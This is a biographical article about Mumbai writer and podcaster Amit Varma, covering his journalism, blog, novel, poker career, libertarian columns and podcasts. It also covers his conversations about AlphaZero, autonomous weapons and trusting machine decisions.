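# Amit Varma: his career in journalism and podcasting, and his conversations about AI

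## Advertising, cricket journalism, India Uncut, a novel and newspaper columns

Amit Varma is an Indian writer and podcaster who lives in Mumbai. He has hosted the long interview podcast The Seen and the Unseen since 2017, and from 2023 to December 2025 he and the economist Ajay Shah presented a weekly show, Everything is Everything. Before these shows, he worked in advertising, television and cricket journalism, wrote the blog India Uncut, published a novel and played poker for a living. In his newspaper columns, which twice won him the Bastiat Prize for Journalism, he argues from the libertarian position that individual consent comes first and the state must always justify its use of force. In recent years he has also discussed artificial intelligence with his guests.

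### From copywriting to Cricinfo

This account of Varma's early years comes almost entirely from Varma himself. In *The Hunter Becomes the Hunted*, the 200th episode of The Seen and the Unseen, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan interviewed Varma, who usually hosts the show. He described growing up in a house with thousands of books. At about ten he picked up Dostoevsky's *House of the Dead* because he thought it was about zombies, then went on to read other Russian writers and Shakespeare. He studied English literature at Fergusson College in Pune. By then he wanted to be a writer, and advertising copywriting looked like a job where he could write.

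In *The Life and Times of Amit Varma*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Grand Tamasha, Varma told Milan Vaishnav of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that he entered advertising in the mid-1990s, spent a few years in television at MTV and Channel V, and tried and failed to run a business in the early 2000s. He came up with the title "Bakra" while at MTV, according to IVM Podcasts' *Ep. 156*. According to the biographical note on his own site, he became a journalist in 2001, was managing editor of the cricket site Cricinfo from 2003 to 2008, and was later a consulting editor at Yahoo. He told Vaishnav that the writing drew him to cricket journalism more than the cricket did, and that he worked there as an outsider, looking at the game through economics, for instance.

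### India Uncut

Varma began the blog during his Cricinfo years, attracted by the lack of rules. He told Vaishnav that a newspaper article had to be 800 to 1,000 words, whereas a post could be 80 or 8,000. He did not have to follow the news cycle, keep to one specialty or write in a house style. He posted five times a day for about five years and thought it was excellent practice.

In the same interview he put the total at about 1,000 posts, but five posts a day for five years comes to roughly 9,000. Either the transcript is faulty or he posted far less often than he remembers.

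The blog's dates are also uncertain, even in Varma's own notes. His personal site gives its active years as 2004 to 2008. *About*, the introduction to his newsletter, gives 2004 to 2009, while India Uncut's *About Amit Varma* (2019) describes it as probably India's most widely read blog between 2003 and 2009. Varma told Vaishnav that he blogged a lot around 2009 and 2010 and then lost interest. Blogs tend to end gradually, so the notes may simply differ in how they count the last months, when posts were few.

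Besides the blog, Wikipedia's *India Uncut* lists a section of short notices by several contributors on books, films and albums, and another with quiz questions and a themed crossword. It also records that the blog received its widest attention after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, which Varma had narrowly escaped. His post about that night drew heavy traffic, and he appeared on *Larry King Live*. In 2009 BusinessWeek put him on its list of India's 50 most powerful people.

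Varma thinks blogs declined because social media took over their functions one at a time. Twitter took over very short posts and recommendations of things to read, and Facebook and Instagram took over personal posts. People stopped typing in a site's address and followed the links in their feeds instead. By 2020 the economics blog Marginal Revolution was the only one he still read regularly. His account plausibly explains why readers left, but not quite why he stopped blogging. He says he had run out of energy, his novel had just come out, and he had discovered poker.

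A newsletter arrives in the reader's inbox, so the reader doesn't have to remember a web address. Varma regards newsletters as the nearest thing to the old blogs, and in 2020 he started one called India Uncut. He told subscribers that he wanted to write more, without the constraints of publications and house styles, which is more or less why he had started the blog.

### My Friend Sancho

Varma's one novel was longlisted for the Man Asian Literary Prize in 2008, while it was still a manuscript, and Hachette India published it in May 2009. Its narrator, Abir Ganguly, is a young crime reporter on a Mumbai tabloid who shares his flat with a jealous talking lizard. One night the police invite him along to an arrest and, in a case of mistaken identity, kill a Muslim man in his own home. Abir keeps quiet about having been there. His editor then assigns him a human-interest story about the dead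 man. Abir has to interview the man's daughter, Muneeza, and falls in love with her, but she leaves him when she learns what he has concealed. The book ends as he telephones her and she comes to the phone.

In *Rich themes, poorly explored*, a review for Business Standard, Anoothi Vishal found the novel's writing crisp and its newsroom convincing, but thought it lacked depth. She objected that police killings and religious discrimination stay in the background, and that Varma never asks what Abir's cowardice does to him beyond breaking his heart. Varma explained in an interview with Business Standard that he had kept to the love story on purpose and thought writing should entertain. He told Deccan Herald that he wanted to write something between an airport novel and a heavy literary one.

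Other readers found more in the book. Himal's review, *Man is mandir*, treated it as a complicated novel about secularism. A blogger at noenthuda enjoyed a libertarian speech by a possibly corrupt police inspector (*My Friend Sancho Review*, 2009), but warned that anyone new to Varma's columns would pass over it as gibberish. The blogger advised reading a few dozen India Uncut posts first.

Open Magazine's *Silent Bestsellers* reported sales of over 15,000 copies within months of publication. Varma's biographical notes call the book the biggest-selling debut novel of 2009. The sales figure is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because Open did not rank the year's debuts. Varma told the magazine at the time that he had been confident he had written something enjoyable and thought-provoking. He later called it a "pretty shitty novel" when talking to Vaishnav, and "one mediocre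 book" in the newsletter's introduction. The works he lists do not include the larger second novel he was already writing in 2009.

### Poker and *Pragati*

Around 2010 Varma went to the offshore casinos of Goa, had a lucky first weekend and decided to play poker professionally. He did so for about five years and wrote a column on the game, "Range Rover", for the *Economic Times*. Poker appealed to him because it was a game of skill and, unlike his other intellectual pursuits, might make him money. He earned more than he would have in any other work, but never enough to stop working.

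He quit poker in 2015, partly because it demanded an obsession that left room for nothing else. He felt he was getting better at poker and stupider at everything else. He also had moral objections. In his farewell to the game, which the blogger Eugene Wei reproduced in *Quitting poker*, Varma wrote that many of his opponents were addicted gamblers and that he sometimes saw no difference between himself and a drug dealer. He argued that a poker player can never get rich by enriching others, as an author can by enriching readers. In 2017 he returned to editing, relaunching the online magazine *Pragati* as its chief editor and starting several podcasts for it. The Seen and the Unseen also began that year.

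### Bastiat's window and the prizes

Varma also wrote opinion columns during most of this period. He wrote "Thinking it Through" for *Mint*, "Viewfinder" for Yahoo and "Lighthouse" for the *Hindu BusinessLine*, and contributed to the *Wall Street Journal* and later the *Times of India*. Many of these columns take their method from Frédéric Bastiat, the French economist whose 1850 essay on the seen and the unseen also gave the podcast its name.

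In Bastiat's example, a shopkeeper's son breaks a window. The repair costs six francs, and the neighbours console the father by saying that glaziers must live too. They see the glazier earn six francs but not the shoes that the shopkeeper would have bought with the same money. The shopkeeper is left with a window but no new shoes. The glazier's gain and the shoemaker's loss cancel out, so the town is poorer by one pane of glass. Economists call the forgone shoes an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of money, time or effort. The argument assumes that the shopkeeper would have spent the six francs. If he would have hoarded them while the glazier sat idle, the breakage creates some work, and defenders of public spending in a slump start from that case.

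Reason Foundation's *Bastiat Prize Winners* lists Varma in first place in 2007, for *Mint*, ahead of Clive Crook of *The Atlantic Monthly* and Jonah Goldberg of *National Review*, and again in 2015, for India Uncut. His biographical note calls him the first person to win twice, which the list supports, since Tim Harford of the *Financial Times* did not take his second first prize until 2016. The 2015 award was worth $10,000 and went to the writer who best explained the importance of freedom, according to Reason Foundation's *Finalists for the 2015 Bastiat Prize for Journalism* (2015). The judges were therefore rewarding skill in arguing for a position they already favoured, so the prize does not show that the winner's economics is correct.

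In 2007 Julian Morris of the International Policy Network, quoted by labnol, compared Varma's use of satire to Bastiat's. Varma has named Bastiat as a model, in a BusinessLine report that kmhouseindia's *Bastiat Prize for BLink columnist Amit Verma* (2015) reposted. His satire can be broad. One of his "Lighthouse" columns is a letter from an English cow with a liver illness. European rules for organic farms require her owners to try homeopathy first, and she explains the placebo effect and regression to the mean to a slower-witted friend.

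### Consent, coercion and the cost of government

The *Wall Street Journal* pieces are more conventional in form. In *Bollywood hails the free market*, Varma (2007) welcomed *Guru*, whose businessman hero battles import duties and licences, as perhaps the first Hindi film to treat free markets as a force for good. In an earlier column, from November 2005, he answered critics of India's call centres, one of whom had likened conditions there to Roman slave ships. He replied that the roughly 350,000 people in the industry had chosen their jobs from a wider range of options than his own generation had when he was a student in the early 1990s. He argued that the critics were comparing the work with a utopia, when what mattered to the workers was how it compared with the other jobs they could get. This is opportunity cost again, applied to a person's career. The argument is good against closing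 call centres but weaker against improving them, since the best job on offer can still be worse than it needs to be.

The general theory behind these columns appears in one with the title "Every Act of Government is an Act of Violence". Varma summarised it for Vaishnav and argued it at greater length in The Seen and the Unseen's *Libertarianism*, an episode in which Pawan Srinath, a colleague at *Pragati*, interviewed him. It runs roughly as follows:

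1. In private life, decent people respect consent. Two friends at dinner do not force each other to eat a particular dish or to pay the bill.
2. The same standard should govern relations between the state and its citizens.
3. The state pays for everything it does with money that it takes from people by force.
4. Therefore every state action has a moral cost, on top of the opportunity cost of the money, and whoever proposes the action should count both.

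His usual example is a government statue of a hero. Someone who wants the statue is asking the government to take the money from everyone else, including the beggar who pays indirect tax on soap. Varma also calls taxation part-time slavery, because a person who pays about a third of their income in tax works four months of the year for the government. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is stronger than the argument needs, since a taxpayer, unlike a slave, can change jobs or stop working. Step 3 requires only that tax is compulsory, which nobody disputes.

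The argument depends mostly on step 2. Varma defends it with John Locke's idea that people own themselves, from which he derives rights against interference, such as free speech and property. He admits a difficulty, which he calls the liberal paradox. Protecting these rights requires police, courts and an army, and paying for them infringes the right to property. So he is not an anarchist, and on his own view some coercion is justified.

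Varma also argues from results, borrowing an argument from the libertarian writer John Stossel. When a customer buys a coffee for 180 rupees, the customer and the seller both say thank you, because each prefers what they got to what they gave. Varma concludes that every voluntary exchange benefits both sides, and that a government which blocks such exchanges destroys value. His reasons for leaving poker do not fit easily with this conclusion. Nobody forced his opponents to play, yet he came to think that they were losing by their own choices and that he was exploiting them. If he was right, consent does not guarantee mutual benefit, at least where addiction is involved.

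Srinath raised the standard objection to this position, public goods. Clean air is the textbook example. No seller can withhold it from people who have not paid, so each person has a reason to let others pay, and the market supplies too little. Varma answered that he would dispute that markets fail where they are free to function, but he set that aside. He wanted only for both parties to start from the fact that government action has a downside, after which reasonable people could disagree about airports. He similarly told Vaishnav that he had given up arguing over where to draw the line and asked only that people take the violence into account.

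This request to account for moral harm is hard to refuse, and it concedes a good deal. A factory's smoke enters the lungs of neighbours who never agreed to it, so by Varma's own test inaction also does moral harm, which an honest account would include. He also doesn't always stay neutral about where the line falls. In the same conversation with Srinath, he called government regulation of markets "always counterproductive", and supported this mainly by observing that prosperity has spread along with free markets over 250 years.

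Varma also sets the limits of the state differently in different pieces. With Srinath, he described the classical liberal ideal as a "night watchman" state that only protects rights. But in a column calling for a second Indian freedom struggle, written during Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption ombudsman, he also allowed the state to provide basic services and said it need not stop spending on education. His other aims included fewer business licences, stronger protection for speech and property, and freedom for farmers to sell their land for other uses.

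He told Srinath that the gap was tactical. Nobody consents to the state they are born into, and no one is going to redesign it from scratch, so in his columns he proposes one step at a time. Each reform should either shrink the government's role or leave it the same size and add some competition. School vouchers, which Varma recommended in the *Wall Street Journal Asia* in January 2007, keep the taxes and let parents choose where the money goes. He cited surveys by the education charity Pratham in which more than half of first-graders dropped out before the eighth grade and 35% of schoolchildren aged seven to 14 could not read a simple paragraph. In the slums of Hyderabad, 65% of schoolchildren already attended private schools for which their parents paid, while opening a private school legally in New Delhi took 14 licences from four authorities. These figures are strong evidence that state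 schools were failing and that poor parents knew it. They don't show whether vouchers would help more children learn to read, and India, as he noted, had no voucher scheme yet on which to test this.

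## How The Seen and the Unseen and Everything is Everything were made

### From 20 minutes to twelve and a half hours

Amit Doshi, who ran the podcast network IVM, gave Varma the idea of making a podcast. Varma did not listen to podcasts, but he met Doshi at a restaurant in Juhu, Mumbai, and decided to try. He planned 20-minute episodes on the unintended consequences of public policy, which suited the title he borrowed from Bastiat. He recalled in the 200th episode of The Seen and the Unseen that he had first planned to talk through a theme between sound bites from several people, but this was too much trouble, so he settled for plain interviews. Rajagopalan, his guest on several of the pilots, thought the podcast was a bad idea and could not see why anyone would listen to the two of them discuss the minimum wage.

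The Seen and the Unseen started in 2017. At first, Varma believed that he had to hook listeners within 15 seconds and could not keep them for more than 20 minutes. One early episode, with his friend Mohit Satyanand, lasted about ten minutes. He changed his mind after episode 26, in which he and Rajagopalan talked for over an hour about the right to property, which India removed from its list of fundamental rights in 1978. He noticed that his longest episode was also his best so far.

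After that the episodes kept getting longer. In October 2018 Varma's episode on #MeToo, with Supriya Nair and Nikita Saxena, ran for an hour and a quarter. Eleven months later "Twelve Dream Reforms", in which Varma and three guests proposed three reforms each, ran for three hours and 53 minutes. The 200th episode, in late 2020, ran for about five hours, the longest up to then. By then Varma was producing the show himself. He and IVM had parted in 2019, probably in the last weeks of the year, since his notes for the 4 November episode still advertised the company's app. He told Rajagopalan that he was proud of his work from about episode 80 or 90 onwards and did not like the early episodes at all.

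In *India*, an interview for DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Varma said he moved from quick looks at a topic to discussions of two to four hours, and then to interviews about a person's whole life, which he compares to oral history. He said these interviews could take six to ten hours, and that his longest episode is twelve and a half hours.

V Ravichandar, who has campaigned for decades for better city government in Bangalore, appeared on both versions of the show. His early appearance, episode 48, was titled "Reforming Urban Governance". He returned in February 2026 for episode 438 of The Seen and the Unseen, which lasted just over four hours and covered his life, his times and what he had learned from his work for the city. Varma's notes for that episode link to Bangalore's new governance law, a novel by Abraham Verghese and the television series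 *Breaking Bad*.

Very long interviews have lately been less common than the show's reputation suggests. An event listing for Ashoka University's *The Art of Questioning* gave the usual length as four to eight hours, but the ten episodes Varma released between 29 December 2025 and 4 May 2026 averaged about three and a half hours. They ranged from two hours and 24 minutes to four hours and 35 minutes, and only four ran longer than four hours.

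### Varma's case for length

Varma argues first that people listen to podcasts while commuting, exercising or doing errands, and so are a captive audience. Someone watching a YouTube video can open another tab or pick up a book, but a runner is unlikely to stop and look for a different podcast, so the host doesn't need to win the listener over in the first few seconds. This is a good reason to think people will keep a long episode playing, but a weaker reason to think they will follow all of it, because a person who is driving or shopping has less attention to spare.

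Varma points out that many listeners speed up the playback. He told Grand Tamasha that he speaks at about 150 words a minute and that almost nobody exceeds 200. At double speed, 160 words a minute becomes 320 and a three-hour episode takes 90 minutes, so someone with a 45-minute commute each way can finish it in a day. The twelve-and-a-half-hour episode would take six and a quarter hours, or a little over four days of the same commute. Varma advises beginners to increase the speed gradually, to 1.2 times normal and then 1.5, until each step sounds natural. He plays some shows at 2.5 times, which would turn 160 words a minute into 400.

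He also said that the brain can process about 500 words a minute. That is more than three times the speed of ordinary speech, and experiments suggest that most people would stop following well before then. In a 1969 review of research on accelerated speech, the psychologists Emerson Foulke and Thomas Sticht concluded that comprehension falls slowly up to about 275 words a minute and faster after that. In *Learning in double time* (2021), Dillon Murphy and colleagues showed people lecture videos at different speeds and found little loss of comprehension at double speed, but a decline beyond it. Varma's argument therefore holds without the 500 figure, because double speed is enough to fit three hours of audio into a day's commute. However, the people in Murphy's experiment were watching lectures for a test, and someone listening on a run may understand less.

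Varma accepts that everyone spends part of the day scrolling, but he thinks the same people also crave depth. They watch a series for eight or nine hours at a stretch, or start with a Wikipedia article and end up watching 40 videos. He told DW Akademie that an expert's views are easy to find in short interviews, which tend to repeat one another. A long conversation can also cover the expert's parents, childhood and private worries, which in his view makes the ideas easier to understand. He added that an eight-hour episode has a different rhythm from eight one-hour episodes because nobody is hurrying to make a point. He does not claim that long forms are superior, and many of his own blog posts were a paragraph or a couple of lines.

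### Are the longer episodes more popular?

Varma told DW Akademie that his longer episodes are always the most popular. In 2020 he said he thought nearly all of his 25 most popular episodes ran for more than two hours. He added that his episodes with the political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta and the economist Karthik Muralidharan had the two best first weeks that year, and that both lasted more than three hours.

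Rajagopalan disputed the inference when Varma made it in the 200th episode. She argued that popularity goes with quality, and that a conversation runs long when it is going well. Varma's account of how he works supports her. He decides on the length while recording, and continues for as long as he is enjoying the conversation and the guest has the time and energy. He had already conceded to Vaishnav that making an episode longer would not by itself bring more downloads. If he lets his best conversations run, his longest episodes will tend to be his best, and they could top the list even if most listeners would have preferred them an hour shorter.

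The show's growing audience could also explain the correlation between length and downloads. Episodes grew longer as the audience grew, so a long recent episode may have had more downloads than a short early one simply because more people had heard of the show. Comparing first-week downloads within a single year, as Varma did for Mehta and Muralidharan, deals with this problem, but it can't separate the effect of length from the appeal of two well-known guests. Releasing some good conversations whole and cutting others to an hour would be a better test, though downloads still wouldn't show whether people listened to the end.

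Subject seems to matter too. According to Ashoka University, the 25 most downloaded episodes cover loneliness, healthcare, Kashmir, elections and education. These are mostly public policy topics, which doesn't quite fit Varma's view that people are most interested in the guest's life. The download figures are good evidence for the more modest claim that three-hour episodes do not put off the kind of listener he wants.

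### Guests and interviews

Varma asks each guest for at least three hours. He told Vaishnav that he had turned down Nobel Prize winners because their publishers offered only one hour. He often reads many books to prepare, and he usually starts with the guest's childhood and education. This helps the guest relax and trust him, but he says he does it mainly so that listeners get a sense of the person behind the ideas. He makes it a rule never to interrupt. Afterwards he publishes links to relevant books, articles and earlier episodes. For episode 450 of The Seen and the Unseen, in which two guests picked high and low points from 79 years of Indian independence, the list has 85 entries.

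Varma wants the episodes to last. He told Vaishnav that he ignores the news cycle and makes them for someone listening 30 years later. When Rajagopalan was starting her podcast, Ideas of India, he advised her to think about the newcomer who arrives at episode 100 and wants to binge on the back catalogue. He was less strict about this in the early years. The #MeToo episode, for instance, came out while Indian women were making the accusations it discussed.

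He also told DW Akademie that he would never invite politicians, because they have "too many filters", though there has been at least one exception. Jayaprakash Narayan, his guest for episode 149, "A Life in Indian Politics", founded a political party and sat in a state assembly. Varma invites people he finds interesting and expects to open up, and he often invites them back. Rajagopalan had appeared at least 20 times by the end of 2025, and Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, a public policy centre, 18 times by October 2026.

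This way of choosing and treating guests encourages candour, but it also gives them considerable control over what comes up. For example, Varma recorded long episodes with the journalists Vir Sanghvi and Barkha Dutt without mentioning the Radia tapes, recordings of a corporate lobbyist's phone calls that Indian magazines published in 2010. Both journalists were on the tapes, and critics accused them of carrying messages for the lobbyist, which they denied. Chitranshu Tewari of the news site Newslaundry raised the omission in a 2021 interview, which Rounak Bhat summarised, and Varma discussed his reasons. But a life story that leaves out the best-known controversy in a journalist's career is incomplete, and a listener in 2050 may not know that anything is missing.

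### Listeners and income

DW Akademie puts the audience of The Seen and the Unseen at about 225,000 downloads a month. Varma told his interviewer that he doesn't have detailed figures and doesn't much care how many people are listening. On the app Castbox, the show had 21,554 subscribers and 624,032 plays by spring 2026, or about 1,400 plays per episode. These numbers are compatible with DW Akademie's figure but can't confirm it, because Castbox is only one of many apps. The monthly total also includes downloads of more than 400 older episodes. With two new episodes a month, new episodes can average at most about 112,000 downloads each that month, and they probably get far fewer.

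The show made almost no money while Varma was with IVM. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, he asked listeners for contributions, suggesting the price of a cup of coffee for each episode they enjoyed, or of a lavish lunch if they thought it was worth that much. It was not a subscription, and he promised to keep every episode free. He told DW Akademie that the first month brought in ten times his best-case estimate. Bhat reported that Varma sees this as a sign that writers and podcasters can now earn money from their audiences without going through a platform.

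Varma says he has never looked for sponsors, though he accepts some who approach him. One of them, CTQ Compounds, had a message in four of the eight episodes from late July to early November 2026. His other main source of income is teaching. He launched an online writing course, The Art of Clear Writing, during the pandemic, and told DW Akademie that it still brought in a lot of revenue. He and Shah later started Life Lessons, a course on what he calls essential life skills. In February 2026 Varma was running it with Satyanand, but in his more recent notes he mentions only himself.

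The notes to each episode advertise both courses, so the free podcast also helps Varma find paying students. This fits a distinction he drew in the 200th episode between the work a creator does to reach people and the work that earns money. It also means the show can survive without selling many advertisements, if enough listeners want to contribute or take his courses.

### Everything is Everything

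*Everything is Everything* was shorter and more tightly organised than *The Seen and the Unseen*. Varma told his newsletter readers in *please watch my new youtube show* that he had finally started a video podcast with Shah, which he had planned ages ago and which would come out every Friday. In 2024 they were releasing episodes on YouTube first and then on audio apps. Each episode had a brief introduction followed by numbered chapters with time stamps. The last eight episodes averaged an hour. Their longest up to then came out in February 2025 and ran two hours and 16 minutes. In it, the hosts played a game of calling words and names underrated, overrated or complicated.

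In *Everything is Everything*, one host usually prepared the argument and the other responded. Varma and Shah divided the subjects roughly by interest. Shah led on economics and government, including bankruptcy law, industrial policy and the separation of powers. Varma led on free speech, atheism, chess and the late work of Spanish painters. Sometimes they split a topic. In an episode on regulation, Varma explained the general theory and Shah described what had gone wrong in India. In one on manufacturing, Shah covered the present and Varma the history.

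Shah led the conversation in episode 121, "How to Fix Our GST". India's goods and services tax grew out of a proposal in a 2004 paper he co-wrote, and in the episode he argued that the government had carried out a superb idea badly. He began with economic growth and then turned to cascading taxes. Suppose, for example, that the state charges 10% on every sale. A weaver sells cloth for 100 rupees plus 10 in tax, and a tailor adds 100 rupees' worth of work. The tailor charges 210 rupees plus 21 in tax, so the state collects 31 rupees on goods worth 200, when a single 10% tax would have raised 20. Of the extra 11 rupees, 10 come from taxing the cloth a second time and one comes from taxing the weaver's tax. Under a value-added tax, the tailor gets credit for the 10 rupees already paid, so the state collects 20 in total. Shah then explained how other countries had adopted such taxes, where India's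 version departs from the principle, and how to repair it.

In episode 124, "Gig Work is AWESOME!", Varma and Shah defended jobs such as app-based delivery, which critics regard as exploitation by algorithm. Their written introduction equates gig work with freedom and empowerment. But they spent nearly 16 minutes, the longest chapter of the episode, on the strongest version of the case against it. They spent almost 12 minutes on their main argument in favour, and then discussed gig work in India. This was fairer than the title suggests, though both hosts were on the same side and no critic was there to reply. An interview with a gig worker or a union organiser, which Varma could have recorded for his other podcast, would have tested their position harder.

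The show ended on 6 December 2025 with its 128th episode. Varma and Shah had kept up the pace, releasing 28 episodes in the 28 weeks after their hundredth. On the day of the finale, they also released an episode on ten ideas that had shaped them, including natural selection, spontaneous order and distrust of the state. They spent the first five minutes of the 32-minute finale on their reasons for leaving, then looked back at the work and what they had learned from it. In their written introduction, they explained the decision only in general terms, saying that everything is in flux and that it had been "a fun ride".

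Varma soon returned to video. In 2026 he, Rajagopalan and Kotasthane started another YouTube show, Watching the Wheels, which opened with the episode "Where Have All the Women Gone?" and reached its tenth, on Gandhi, by early October. The Seen and the Unseen has continued throughout, but now comes out fortnightly instead of weekly. In episode 456, released on 2 November 2026, Varma interviewed the data analyst Karthik Shashidhar, who had already been a guest six times. This time they talked about Shashidhar's life, including his decision to leave a conventional career.

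## What Varma and his guests have said about artificial intelligence

Varma is a chess enthusiast and has often discussed artificial intelligence through the game. In January 2018 he invited Devangshu Datta to discuss AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Datta is a financial columnist and serious chess player who has written Business Standard's weekly chess column since the 1990s. DeepMind had announced a month earlier that AlphaZero had learned chess from the rules alone and then beaten Stockfish, the strongest traditional chess program.

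### How AlphaZero learned chess

*Ep 51* of The Seen and the Unseen begins with the older chess programs. Datta explained that an engine such as Stockfish examines the possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, as deep as time allows, and scores the positions it reaches. The possibilities multiply too fast to check them all, so programmers found ways to shorten the search. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees at least an even game, then finds that a second move would let its opponent capture its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking the other replies, because a good opponent would choose that reply or one even worse for the engine.

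Human knowledge comes in at the scoring stage. Programmers wrote formulas for what players learn from their teachers, such as the value of the pieces, pawn structure and control of space. They also added libraries of openings from millions of games, and complete solutions for endings with very few pieces. Varma said people had fed the machine their own shortcuts, along with any biases in them.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules. For each position, its neural network produces a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. The program plays both sides of a game, and training then moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred and its estimates towards the actual result. If it rated a position 0.2 for one side and that side lost, its estimate for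 similar positions falls. The improved network guides a better search in the next game, which produces better training examples. Datta thought AlphaZero judged positions by playing random games from them. Older Go programs did that, but AlphaZero used the network's estimate.

Crowder (2018) wrote in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch* that AlphaZero played itself 44 million times in four hours. According to DeepMind's paper, the games took nine hours, though AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and lost none. Datta, in *CHESS#1278*, gave the score as 64–36, counting each draw as half a point. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo rating scale. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000.

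Datta reasonably warned Varma that Stockfish had played on inadequate hardware and at an odd time control. In a longer match, which DeepMind reported in *Science* in December 2018, Stockfish had better hardware and ordinary tournament time. AlphaZero still won clearly, with 155 wins and six losses in 1,000 games, but its lead had shrunk to about 50 rating points.

Both men were more interested in how AlphaZero played. It gave up pieces for no visible return and then slowly deprived its opponent of useful moves. Datta said this was how Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, might play if he could analyse 80,000 moves a second. Varma quoted Peter Heine Nielsen, Magnus Carlsen's coach, who had always wondered how aliens would play chess and now thought he knew. Varma suggested that a self-taught program was an "unknown unknown", because people do not understand how it reaches its moves,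 and Datta agreed. But *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, later reported that the network had developed many concepts human players use, such as the balance of material, without being given them.

Datta correctly expected other chess programs to pick up AlphaZero's techniques within a year or two. Volunteers launched Leela Chess Zero, an open imitation of AlphaZero, in 2018, and Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network to the program in 2020.

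### Proteins and weapons

When Varma asked what AlphaZero meant for AI in general, Datta answered that self-teaching might suit any problem with simple rules and too many combinations to calculate. His main example was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes up its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting these shapes in 2020, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Datta picked the right problem, but AlphaFold 2 learned from laboratory data rather than self-play. It trained on more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already worked out. A program can learn chess from the results of its own games, but it can't learn from a guess about a protein's shape unless someone has measured the real one.

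Varma told Datta that he had always thought AI added a lot of value to human life, and called it "overwhelmingly an awesome thing". He then asked how justified the recent "alarmism" was, meaning the fear that self-taught programs would become conscious and wipe people out. The word "alarmism" suggests that he was sceptical, but he left the answer to his guest.

Datta preferred to talk about weapons that already existed, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which fires at incoming rockets, and South Korean sentry guns that could ask an intruder for a password and shoot if the answer was wrong. He thought the next step would be a small drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, which a bright 19-year-old could build from parts sold in shops. He described *Slaughterbots*, which shows swarms of such drones, as a seven-minute "documentary" for a United Nations conference. The film is fiction,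 made by campaigners who wanted to ban the drones. Datta thought all this more likely than a conscious AI deciding to kill everyone, which he found a little far-fetched "at the moment".

He expected the science fiction to become real in a couple of years, and it partly has. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones capable of striking without a link to an operator had attacked fighters in Libya the year before, though the report did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts off the pilot. Unlike the hunting swarms in the film, these drones usually attack a target the pilot has already picked. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on such weapons, but did not ban them.

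At the end, Varma said he had talked with a friend about Malvani food, from India's west coast, and then seen advertisements for it in every app he opened. Some people would find this eerie, he said, and others would call it a feature. He asked whether the future looked utopian or dystopian. Datta replied that technology was morally neutral, and gave the example of an autonomous ambulance that could diagnose a patient on the spot.

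### Vasant Dhar and patterns in data

In late 2020, Varma interviewed Vasant Dhar on episode 203 of his podcast, *The Seen and the Unseen*. Dhar, a professor at New York University, had worked on AI since 1979 and founded a hedge fund that traded using machine learning. He had just launched *Brave New World*, a podcast about technology and society after COVID, which Varma was producing for the Data Governance Network. Varma told listeners this at the start. The episode therefore promoted a show he worked on, though he disagreed with Dhar several times.

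Dhar first met AI as a graduate student in Pittsburgh, where he watched an elderly, pipe-smoking doctor discuss a case with a diagnostic program. When the doctor asked the reason for a question about pain in the lower abdomen, the program responded that the answer would help it choose between its two leading hypotheses. Dhar remembered it diagnosing virtually every case correctly, but its makers, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, reported more modest results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982. They found it about as good as hospital clinicians on a set of hard cases but worse than expert discussants, and judged it not reliable enough for clinical use.

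That program reasoned from knowledge that experts had put into it. In the 1990s Dhar moved to programs that find patterns in data. The research company Nielsen gave him the shopping records of 50,000 American households, and his program found that older women in the Northeast did a lot of their shopping on Thursdays. He didn't know why until a manager told him that Thursday was coupon day. Later he ran a Wall Street group's trades through a similar program and found that the trades made three times as much when the market's 30-day volatility was in its lowest quarter. It took him six months of reading to work out why. He concluded that patterns often appear before the reasons for them.

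Varma saw a danger that an analyst who explains a pattern after finding it might be making up the reason without knowing it. He described the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When the experimenters showed an instruction only to the right hemisphere, the patient obeyed it. When they asked why, the left hemisphere, which had not seen the instruction, made up a reason and believed it. Dhar agreed, and said the risk was smaller in fields with good theory and predictable outcomes. Markets have neither, so his volatility finding needed a test on new trades more than an explanation.

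Varma also offered a theory that he said he was making up as he went along. In his account, people who learn what AI can do feel excitement, then arrogance, and then humility when they recognise their own limits. He saw the arrogance in policymakers who believe that data will let them reorder society. He thought that many people never reach humility.

### When to trust a machine

Dhar's rule is to trust a machine when its mistakes are rare and their consequences mild. A trading program can be wrong almost half the time and still deserve trust, because no single mistake matters much. If it makes 1,000 trades with $100 at stake in each and gets 480 wrong, it wins $52,000, loses $48,000 and ends up $4,000 ahead. A driverless car is right far more often, but one mistake can kill a child. Someone working on such cars had told Dhar that a person who always let the car drive would die four or five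 times a year.

Varma recognised this from poker, where a player weighs the probability of each outcome against what it would cost. Dhar accepted the comparison but added that the average outcome isn't all that matters, because a bad enough error can ruin a person. Likewise, a poker player who keeps staking everything on favourable bets will eventually go broke.

They also discussed whether a person can improve on a good machine. Dhar cited Garry Kasparov's view that a human and a computer together play better chess than the computer alone. Varma replied that this used to be true, but that by 2020 the human would only get in the way. Dhar had found the same in finance. He had once given six people at his firm, including himself, a small budget for overriding the trading program, for instance if it was going to buy bonds the day before an expected rise in interest rates. All six did worse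 than the program. In medicine, however, Dhar still wanted an experienced doctor to check a machine's reading of a scan, even though a friend of his had advanced cancer that a human had probably missed in 2014. He said people forgive doctors such errors but hold machines to a higher standard.

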